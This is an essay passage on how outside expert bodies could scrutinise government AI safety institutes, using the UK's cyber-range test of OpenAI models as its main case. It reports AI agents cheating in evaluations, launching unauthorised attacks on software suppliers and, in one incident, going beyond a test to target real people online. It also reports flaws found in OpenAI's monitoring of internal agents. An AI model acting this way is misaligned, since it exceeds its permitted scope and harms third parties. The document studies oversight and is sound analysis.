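Researchers have seldom measured what outside experts achieve. *Expert involvement in policy development* (Fischer, Wentholt and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 103 articles and found little evaluation of experts' effect on policy. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) criticized work on expert networks for consisting mostly of single case studies about scientists, and *Studying expert influence* (Christensen, 2022) made much the same criticism.

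Christensen sets out five better methods. Two of them, tracing a decision step by step and comparing demands with outcomes, are the ones Dür recommended for lobbying. Researchers can also survey officials, though officials may exaggerate how much they listen to experts because it sounds responsible. The other two methods are searching decisions for passages copied from expert reports and counting citations. These last two methods can mislead, since governments also quote reports to reject them, and advice given in conversation leaves no text to find.

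Christensen and Hesstvedt, in *The influence of advisory commissions on policy debates*, counted citations to the reports of nearly 1,600 Norwegian commissions from 1972 to 2017. Commissions with more academics had more impact by this measure. But these were official bodies, which a government had already decided to hear. *Policy impact of the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team* lists everything the team published during the pandemic and identifies which items SAGE or the government's chief advisers considered. Applying the same method to the reports of a shadow body such as Independent SAGE would show whether officials had looked at them.

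The most comparable large study, *Lobbying and Policy Change* by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors, covers 98 lobbying issues in Washington and finds that 60% of campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, which suggests that a bigger budget would not have made Independent SAGE succeed. Baumgartner (2008) told a class at Penn State that about 40% of the important players were government officials, so inside allies are a normal part of such campaigns. Burstein (2020) similarly concluded in *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail* that researchers who expect advocacy to affect policy are disappointed more often than not.

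Baumgartner's team drew its 98 issues at random from those that lobbyists worked on. The cases in the table are there because somebody wrote about them at length, and people write more about groups that won, caused a scandal or had famous members. Suppose that 100 shadow bodies existed and 10 of them changed something. If journalists and scholars covered eight of the 10 successes but only 10 of the 90 failures, a reader would know of 18 bodies and see a 44% success rate, when the true rate was 10%. For example, residents outside Flint may have tested their taps, found nothing wrong and stopped, and nobody would have written a book about it.

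The selection also leans towards Britain and the United States, which supply about three-quarters of the rows. Experts there can oppose the government fairly safely, and inquiries, lawsuits and information requests leave records. Elsewhere a shadow body might work quietly through personal contacts, or experts might not dare to form one.

A fairer sample would draw official committees at random from a list and check whether anyone had tried to shadow them. It would also find official advisers who changed course without pressure from an outside group. The attribution test needs that comparison, and the cases here can rarely provide it.

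## What AI safety institutes do and who checks them now

A shadow body on AI would need an official adviser whose work it could check, and governments have had such advisers for only about three years. AI safety institutes test advanced AI models, mostly for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The UK and the United States each announced an institute in November 2023, and other countries, including Canada and Australia, followed. The British and American institutes can't order a company to do anything. They test models that developers agree to share, and they publish what they and their governments choose.

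### Two institutes and their changes of name

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes the institute as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety "for the public interest". The institute started with £100 million and privileged access to leading companies' models, according to an early profile on the grants database GrantForward. Over the past two years it has grown from dozens of staff to hundreds, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

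In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, gave it a team on criminal misuse and said the institute would focus on risks with security implications. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* (Say) noted that the change followed controversy over signs that the government was becoming less interested in safety.

The government reorganised again in July 2026, scrapping the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moving the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026)). The government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* also announced an AI Taskforce to pursue the growth and prosperity that AI might bring. The Institute for Government warned that redistributing the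 department's work would cause uncertainty and "a loss of focus". The prime minister could move the institute by announcement because no Act of Parliament fixes its duties or its place in government. In August the institute's new director was Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser who had helped to set it up (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)).

The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works on measurement and technical standards. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 (EA Crux Project, *US AI Safety Institute*). In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security (MeriTalk, *Commerce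 Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

CAISI has since changed its name again, and its official page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now calls AI "super intelligence", a term some experts consider more aspirational than accurate. The center's main testing job is to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

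CAISI's budget is very small for its remit. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* put it at $10 million for 2026, the same as in the two years before. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. Without such a law, a commerce secretary can rename the centre or change its purpose, as Lutnick did.

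### How an institute tests a model

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, its account of a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into a company's computer network. The test is a good example of how these evaluations work.

The institute first needs model access, meaning permission to test a model in ways the public cannot. The UK institute gets it through voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. The public version would not be enough for a hacking test, because companies train their models to refuse hacking requests and add filters to block them. Between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute tested an early version without those protections (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew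 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The institute also has to design the test, which it runs in a "cyber range", a simulated network where a model works alone towards a goal. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the institute's earlier ranges, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design.

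The designers of the earlier ranges planted a weakness for the model to find, but Zero Energy had no planted weakness. A success there is more impressive, because the model had to find a way in that the range's designers did not know about. A failure is also harder to interpret, because nobody could be sure beforehand that there was a way in.

The institute ran each model many times, since a single success could be luck.

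| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably above 78%, though not necessarily 100%. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's record is slightly less certain because it leaves out runs that didn't finish.

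The test had three main limits, all published with the results. The model's safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concluded that the result shows a big jump in ability, but does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. Only runs on a corrected network could show how much the error helped.

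The institute reported in 2026 that raising the limit on a model's computing power also changes which tasks it can solve, so GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better with a higher limit. It also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of a run as well as count the successes.

Developers can use the institute's test results to fix problems in their models and to check their own risk ratings. The institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a way to improve the security of their models. OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level of concern, and the institute said its results supported that rating. OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Astra to vetted users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

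That agreement has some value, because a company has commercial reasons to rate its product as less dangerous, though a frightening rating can also be good publicity. But OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical", and the institute only judged whether the models met it. The institute also tested what the models could do without safeguards, but OpenAI released them with safeguards. The public evidence on how well those work comes largely from the company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 therefore still got past the refusals, and OpenAI had chosen the tests.

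Finally, the institute decides what to publish. It released a summary and a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. It had good reason to be careful, since a full account of how a model broke into computer systems could help criminals. But people deciding whether to use the model at launch could rely only on OpenAI's rating.

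De Zoete said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". If the newest models always pass a test, the institute can't use it to judge which of them is more dangerous, except by comparing how long they take and how much they cost to run. The institute has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models in future.

### What an outsider might catch

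Voluntary access gives developers some power over the institute. A company that disliked a report could delay access to its next model, allow less time for testing or refuse access entirely. The institute therefore has an incentive to be tactful in its reports, which also would not reveal tests it had been unable to run. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. It asked the next government to name any that had refused.

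The UK's AI Security Institute seems willing to publish bad news. In September 2026 it reported on its *Blog* that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI still let the institute test its next model two months later.

Politicians can also redirect an institute, and the clearest example is from the United States. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results,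 and asked the White House to let it continue its work and publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

The reported order didn't end all publication. CAISI later released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai launched on 16 June. In July, CAISI and the UK institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and reported that the model trailed the leading American ones at hacking. If CAISI publishes results on Chinese models but keeps those on American models secret, readers will see only the Chinese models' faults.

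CAISI's other duties make this worse. They include guarding against foreign rules that it considers burdensome for American companies, and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed support for the adoption of American AI among CAISI's aims. A body that promotes a product and grades its competitors has a conflict of interest, even if its measurements are sound. CAISI's measurements of Chinese models may well be sound, because the UK institute's tests found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. But the British government also wants growth from AI, and its institute is now in the same department as the taskforce responsible for that growth.

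Staff move between the laboratories and the institutes. Jade Leung, technology chief of the UK's AI Security Institute, had led OpenAI's governance team. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that in August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser and split her time between the two jobs. The institute has also listed leaders who had run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a chair who invests in technology companies. It could hardly do its work without such people, because few others know how to test the laboratories' models. Their past jobs are a reason to publish staff's financial interests and to say who helped test a former employer's model, though they don't show that the institute's reports are biased.

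Unpublished results are the hardest problem for an outsider to detect. If an institute tests ten models and publishes four reassuring reports, a reader can't tell whether the other six results were equally reassuring, too sensitive to release or embarrassing to someone. A public list of every test, with its date and the reason any result was not published, would help without revealing dangerous details.

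An institute's own tests can go wrong as well. On 28 July 2026 the UK institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Some AI agents, models that work through a task on their own, had gone beyond a hacking exercise and targeted real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. It stopped the runs within about an hour and found no evidence of harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

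The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* admits that the institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access and had not built monitoring that could stop them while they worked. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". An outside reviewer could have asked about this beforehand. But the institute said such access was common practice among evaluators, so a reviewer from the same field might have approved it.

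### Official checks and their use so far

Ministers have often used their power over the institutes, but mainly to rename and move them. They can demand a review of the tests, though they have less reason to if the results suit them. After the July incident, the British government did not make the institute's staff available to a magazine for comment, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

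Parliamentary committees can question the institutes in public, as the Commons committee did in 2024. Most Commons committees mirror a department, so the institute's clearest line of scrutiny weakened when its old department ended. The committee that covers the Cabinet Office mainly examines the civil service and the constitution. At a House hearing in January 2026, Obernolte discussed CAISI's resources, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, agreed that it could "certainly benefit" from more (FedScoop). Budd's letter is closer to a real check because it challenged a specific reported order. So far legislators have mostly asked whether the institutes have enough access, money and freedom, and have left the institutes to judge the quality of their own tests.

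State auditors are well suited to that work. GAO, Congress's audit agency, compared hundreds of bank failures with the rules regulators had followed, and the EPA's inspector general examined the agency's handling of Flint. But both reviews came after serious failures. Neither GAO nor Britain's National Audit Office seems to have published an audit of an AI safety institute's tests.

Courts have played little part in checking AI safety institutes. Judges overturned vaccine policy and ruled against the climate working group because officials had broken particular laws. An institute's test report doesn't forbid or permit anything, so a company or campaigner would struggle to find a decision to challenge. Freedom-of-information requests, which revealed how Flint had chosen which homes to test, are more promising, but exemptions for security and commercial secrets would cover much of an AI institute's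 work.

AI safety institutes have the skills to find technical mistakes in each other's work. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and worked together again on Kimi K3 in 2026. An international network of institutes also meets to agree on good testing practice, and the UK and Australia have agreed to share research. This work is mostly cooperative, and two institutes that build a test together may both miss its errors. Each also has diplomatic reasons not to embarrass the other. One institute would provide a stronger check if it reran another's test without help and published the differences.

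The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. Under the AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled those powers to begin in August 2026, so there is little record of their use. The office supervises companies and has no authority over the UK institute or CAISI, but its tests could reveal something that either institute had missed.

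*New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article from the payments news site The Paypers, describes two American state laws that also apply to developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

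Illinois has gone further with a law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such rule in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could give the public something to compare with an institute's findings. If an auditor found a weakness in a company's safeguards that a government test had missed, people would have reason to question the test.

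None of the three state laws would have required a government institute to report an incident like the one in July. The UK institute disclosed the July incident voluntarily and said it intended to ask METR, a nonprofit group that tests AI models, for an independent review.

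## Could a shadow body check an AI safety institute?

No outside group seems to check the AI safety institutes' tests regularly. Several groups examine AI companies, and a few have criticised governments' plans for AI, but the public learned of the UK institute's July incident because the institute reported it. A shadow body could do some useful checking by reading what the institutes publish. To repeat their most important tests, it would also need a company's permission to use a model with its safeguards off, which it can't simply buy.

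### Who examines companies and who examines governments

METR, the group the UK institute wanted to review its July incident, has the best claim of any outside AI body to have changed something. In October 2026 it reported gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws, but METR had not evaluated that claim, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the company's current system as a series of layers, with probes of a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer and an investigating AI agent, followed by a human response.

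This case does fairly well on the attribution test, because METR named specific faults and OpenAI announced fixes almost at once. But OpenAI had invited METR in, so the case is weak evidence of how a company, or an institute, would treat a critic it hadn't chosen.

METR has since gained more inside access. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began a pilot in November in which staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work in a secure environment on its premises. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and the timing of publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive.

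Most other outside bodies also look at developers. Epoch AI, a research group, measures what models can do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. No company scored above a C+ in the 2025 editions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute works on how auditors could examine developers. It is hard to trace a change at a company to any of these three, because a company that improves its safety policy after a bad grade may also be responding to a new state law, its own staff or a competitor.

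Two projects have addressed governments on AI policy, but neither examined how an institute tests models. In July 2025 a coalition of campaign groups published the People's AI Action Plan as an alternative to the White House's plan. The two came out the same week, too late for the coalition to influence the White House's version. The People's Panel on AI brought together members of the public around the time of the UK's AI summit in November 2023, and they asked for citizens to have a continuing say in how the country governs AI.

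Some international panels that may look like rivals to the institutes are official bodies. The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI in 2025. The independent-minded computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinated it, according to AISI's blog. The report reviews research on AI's progress and risks and describes where experts disagree. Its contributors could say that a kind of test is unreliable, but they would be an awkward choice to investigate the institute that organised their work.

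### Data and a second audience

Flint's residents could replace a wrong official figure because anyone can fill a bottle with tap water. Outsiders could do something similar with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They could run their own hacking tests, without asking permission, on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open models that the UK institute compared with closed ones. The institute's main testing software, Inspect, is free to use. Testing the closed models in that comparison would be harder.

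An outside check would be particularly useful in the United States, because CAISI has recently published assessments of Chinese models and also has a duty to promote American ones. If an outside team got the same scores for the Chinese models, that would answer the suspicion that CAISI marks them down, while different scores would give CAISI a specific discrepancy to explain.

A shadow body also needs someone who can act on its findings when the institute won't. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the December report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those organisations, and the insurers that cover them against hacking, are an obvious audience for a second opinion. But US insurers had a legal reason to follow the official vaccine committee, so they had an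 existing list to keep to when they stopped trusting it. No comparable rule ties cyber insurers to an AI institute's findings, so they can read a shadow body's report and change nothing.

American states are a more promising audience, because some already regulate AI developers. The paediatricians' academy could turn to 29 states because states write their own vaccine schedules. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would override state rules on the specific safety functions it covers, while leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a separate proposal from OpenAI and found that it covered the overriding of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods or the assessors it relied on. Under either version, states could lose the power to act on the dangers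 that the institutes test for, and a shadow body on AI might then lose its most useful audience.

### Money, people and disagreement

Finding members with no financial ties to AISI could be hard, because the institute funds a good part of the field. It paid Epoch AI to study why AI researchers disagree about automating their own work. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced support for 60 research projects, with £27 million from the institute and its partners. A researcher who hopes for a grant next year has a reason to soften criticism of the institute, though none of this shows that recipients would do so. A shadow body should probably not have members who hold AISI grants.

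The number of experts needed depends on the task. Behdinan and colleagues recommended six to twelve members for an expert group, and enough university researchers understand testing to fill a panel of that size. Rerunning the tests requires people who can build and attack computer networks, and many of them work for the laboratories, the institutes or firms that serve both. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, has published research with the UK institute. METR may examine the institute and already examines OpenAI. These ties make each group better informed, but the same few people could end up checking one another.

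A shadow body should publish its members' disagreements from the start. The International AI Safety Report already sets out areas of dispute, so a shadow body that hid its own would look less open than the official report. Members would also disagree in good faith about AI tests, because two experts can accept every number in the December report and still differ about what it means for a real company, as the check below shows.

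### Checking the December report from the text

In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, the UK institute set out to learn whether a model could break into a company network on its own when the network's security design had been reviewed by experts. An outsider with the report and some security training can start by comparing that aim with the network the institute built.

The fictional company had separate network areas for its offices, system managers and research. Each model started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research area's administrator. The institute had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The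 network had no real users to trick. It also had no cloud services, which Zorz quotes the institute as calling unusual today.

The institute disclosed all of this itself. A reviewer would have to judge how much each item matters, and the router error probably matters most. It let a model fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge. A reviewer would most need to know how many of the 23 successful runs depended on that shortcut. If all of them did, the test shows much less about getting past the outer defences than the headline suggests, though what the models did next would still be impressive.

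The reviewer can also compare the result with OpenAI's definition of "Critical", the rating the institute said the test supported. A model can qualify in two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real and critical systems without human help. The second is to invent and carry out a complete new attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The December test has no bearing on the first, because it used one simulated network. It supports the second if a network with Credential Guard off and missing updates counts as well defended. Panel members might disagree about that and still think the rating wise, since OpenAI had originally said only that it couldn't rule "Critical" out, and rating a model too low could do serious harm.

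Next, the reviewer should check how many networks the institute used. Twelve successes in 12 runs is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy. It is much weaker evidence about company networks in general, because every run used the same network. The AI Security Institute has built a series of harder test networks since April, so the reviewer should also ask how the models did on the others.

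Irregular's results help here, because the firm tried GPT-6 Astra on many targets, including real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
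| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks), average | 27% | 59% |

Both testers found a large improvement from one model to the next, so the institute's result isn't a fluke of its own method. But while the success rate on the institute's test rose from zero to 100%, the newer model still failed most of Irregular's hard challenges and all of its elite ones. A careful reviewer would also ask why GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Irregular's hard challenges than on its easy ones, since the labels may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for every model.

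A reviewer could also find possible conflicts of interest using only public information. SpecterOps, which helped to build Zero Energy, joined OpenAI's partner network on 5 November, five days before the institute began testing GPT-6.2 Astra. SpecterOps (2026) announced that it would help customers use OpenAI's cyber models. It also sells test networks for AI. It therefore gains if OpenAI's models look strong, but also if its own networks look hard to beat. There is no sign that either of these opposing interests affected the test. The reviewer would check whether the institute had told its readers about the partnership and, if not, ask it to.

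Finally, a reviewer should look for detail about failures. In its April test, the AI Security Institute divided the attack into 32 steps and reported how far each model got. Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16, half the attack. The same figures for GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy would show whether it failed near the start or near the end, which matters for judging how suddenly the new ability appeared.

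### Repeating the test

Outsiders need the model without its safeguards if they are to repeat the test itself, because a team using the public version would mainly measure its refusals. An independent measure of refusals would also be useful, and a team could attempt it without special access. But OpenAI might close the team's account, so the team should ask for written permission first.

Even a team with the right model would have to copy the institute's settings. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A team that stopped every run at 50 million tokens would cut off at least half of the successful ones, and might honestly report that the model usually fails.

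Some questions also need the test network. Suppose that the institute repaired the router and GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in only six of 12 new runs. With the original 12 successes, that makes 24 runs and six failures, all in the second batch. If the repair had made no difference, the chance of all six falling there would be

(12 choose 6) ÷ (24 choose 6) = 924 ÷ 134,596 ≈ 0.7%

so the team could be confident that the router error had helped the model. If it succeeded in nine of the 12, the same calculation gives 220 ÷ 2,024, or about 11%, and the team would need more runs to be sure.

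Reading the run records would be an easier way to answer some of these questions, since they show which runs used the router error and whether a model cheated. This autumn the institute released Transect, a free tool that helps people follow what an agent did and check their reading against the record. But the records are the most sensitive part of the material, because they contain the attack techniques that the models invented.

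### Is money the obstacle?

The model usage is cheap. At the median costs, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at $168 each and 11 runs of GPT-6 Astra at $429 each come to about $6,700, a small fraction of the £40,000 that Independent SAGE raised from donors. Constantin reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Another 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on a repaired network would cost about $2,000.

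If an outside team put four specialists on a similar network for the five months that Zero Energy took, at $200,000 a year each (an assumption, and perhaps a low one), it would spend about $333,000 on staff, or some fifty times the cost of the runs. A foundation could afford that sum, which is close to what Marc Edwards estimated that his team had spent on Flint and somewhat more than the gift that started the Vaccine Integrity Project.

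A shadow body would need OpenAI's permission to use its models without the usual limits and the institute's permission to see its network and records, however much money it had. SpecterOps' partnership shows that OpenAI does give some outside firms its cyber models for authorised work. But OpenAI may soon end a partnership with a firm that uses this access to contradict a flattering test.

### Four designs

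A shadow body could take several forms.

| Design | What it could check | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of published work | Whether the conclusions follow from the tests | A few experts and a small budget | Sees only what the institute publishes |
| Replication team | Whether the results hold up | Engineers, computing power and, for closed models, a company's consent | The company can refuse |
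| Panel of former institute staff | Whether the procedures are sound and which questions the institute avoids | People free to talk about their old work | Confidentiality and loyalty |
| Body with access guaranteed by law | Run records and unpublished tests | A new law | The government controls its budget |

The reviewer is the easiest to set up and resembles the dismissed air pollution panel, which answered the government's questions about its drafts. It could publish within weeks of each institute report, which matters because a review six months later would concern a model people had stopped using. This design works worst where the institute publishes least. If officials have told CAISI to stop publishing its results, as claimed in reports mentioned in Senator Budd's letter, an American reviewer would be especially needed but would have little to review.

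A replication team would produce the kind of evidence that made Flint's residents hard to ignore. It should start with open-weight models, which no company can withhold, and move to closed ones if it earns a reputation for accuracy. I expect its early results to be dull, because the institutes are competent and most of their numbers will probably hold up. Confirming those numbers would still be useful to people who distrust the government.

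Former staff know which tests the institute dropped, how long it had with each model and who disagreed with whom about the wording. The UK institute is now large enough that it will soon have many former staff. Many will have signed confidentiality agreements, and some will have joined the laboratories whose models they tested. OpenAI's rules for its own assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a panel of former officials would need rules at least as strict. The panel would also do better as part of a mixed group than alone. Team B showed the danger of picking only people with the same view, and former colleagues tend to share a view of the institute, whether favourable or hostile.

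A body with a legal right of access would be the most powerful, but it would no longer be a shadow body, because a parliament would have given it official standing. It could also be underfunded, as Canada's budget officer was when the new office soon received much less money than the government had promised. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a better model because it works for Congress rather than for the departments it examines.

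Nothing prevents a group from starting with reviews and adding the rest as it can.

### Proposals for access by law

Several people have proposed giving outsiders a right of access, but mostly to companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access. Anthropic has since begun working with some, and a White House accord has encouraged similar steps across the industry. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed at which AI improves itself, and a slower pace of development generally.

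Other proposals overlap with his. Anthropic's June framework would have developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release and to support independent assessments. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, wants a third-party organisation to keep a few people inside each laboratory at all times, reading its internal messages and asking to interview its executives. He argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions a company makes long before it has a finished model to test.

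These would help a shadow body indirectly. An evaluator inside OpenAI could learn whether the company gave the institute the same model it later released, which nobody can tell from the institute's report. But the right to examine OpenAI would not let the evaluator examine the institute. Amodei's five elements all place duties on developers. OpenAI's proposal would strengthen the public testers, but that part of it would not add anyone to check them.

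A short clause could fill the gap. It might require an institute to give an outside reviewer the run records of any test it has publicly relied on, and to publish the reviewer's conclusions with only dangerous details removed. The reviewer would follow the same confidentiality rules as the institute's staff and would read the records in a secure room, without needing a copy. In the UK, the clause would have to be part of a larger law, because no Act of Parliament sets out the institute's duties. In the United States, Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law would be the natural place for it.

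### Objections

Companies share secrets with the institutes voluntarily, and might share less if they expected outsiders to read the results. This seems to me the most serious objection, because a shadow body could weaken the institute it was meant to improve. The loss would be worst for the tests that matter most, those on unreleased models without safeguards. A shadow body that begins with published reports and open-weight models avoids the problem but misses the most sensitive work. Giving the shadow body a legal right of access would largely solve the problem only if the law also required companies to give the institute access, which neither Britain nor the United States does now.

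The US government classifies its process for measuring AI models' hacking ability, so no unofficial group will get access to it. Outsiders should be careful about what they infer from that secrecy. Team B took the lack of evidence for a Soviet weapon as a hint that it might exist, and a critic could easily treat every unpublished test as a cover-up. It would be fairer to press for a list of tests, with a reason for each one left unpublished, and leave the contents to auditors with security clearance.

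Publishing a thorough check might also help criminals, because the models in the December test devised new techniques and a detailed explanation would show others how to use them. But a reviewer can count the runs that used the router error without describing the attack, and the security industry has long told the owner of a flawed system before telling the public. METR's October review is a reasonable precedent. METR published its findings about OpenAI's monitoring, and by the time Reuters reported them, OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards. One drawback of telling the owner first is delay, which would weaken a body that depends on speed.

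If a shadow body and an official institute disagree, the public may not know whom to believe. Two teams with different token limits can get different answers from the same model, and a newspaper could report that as experts contradicting each other even though they ran different tests. Agreeing the settings in advance, or at least publishing them, would prevent many such stories. The British institute has kept its initials through a change of name, and the American one has had several versions of its name, so a group called "Independent AISI" would easily be confused with the official bodies, as "Independent SAGE" was with SAGE.

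A shadow body could also be captured. A laboratory that dislikes an institute's findings would gain from a respectable critic of the institute, and might fund one. A government that dislikes its own institute might also welcome such a critic. Even an evaluator that takes no money from companies depends on them for access to models, and under Anthropic's framework the developer would engage its own evaluator. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf was writing about pacing AI, not about watchdogs, but the same suspicion applies to any scheme that lets laboratories choose their examiners.

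Publishing the donors would not be enough, because a body can be open about its money and still depend on it. If a review panel costs only a few hundred thousand dollars a year, it can refuse money from laboratories and the institute, and cap what it takes from any one foundation. The replication team has a harder problem, because it needs access to a company's model even if it refuses the company's money. It could limit the company's influence by announcing each request for access and each refusal on the day it happened. The public could then see if a company let in friendly testers and turned away others.
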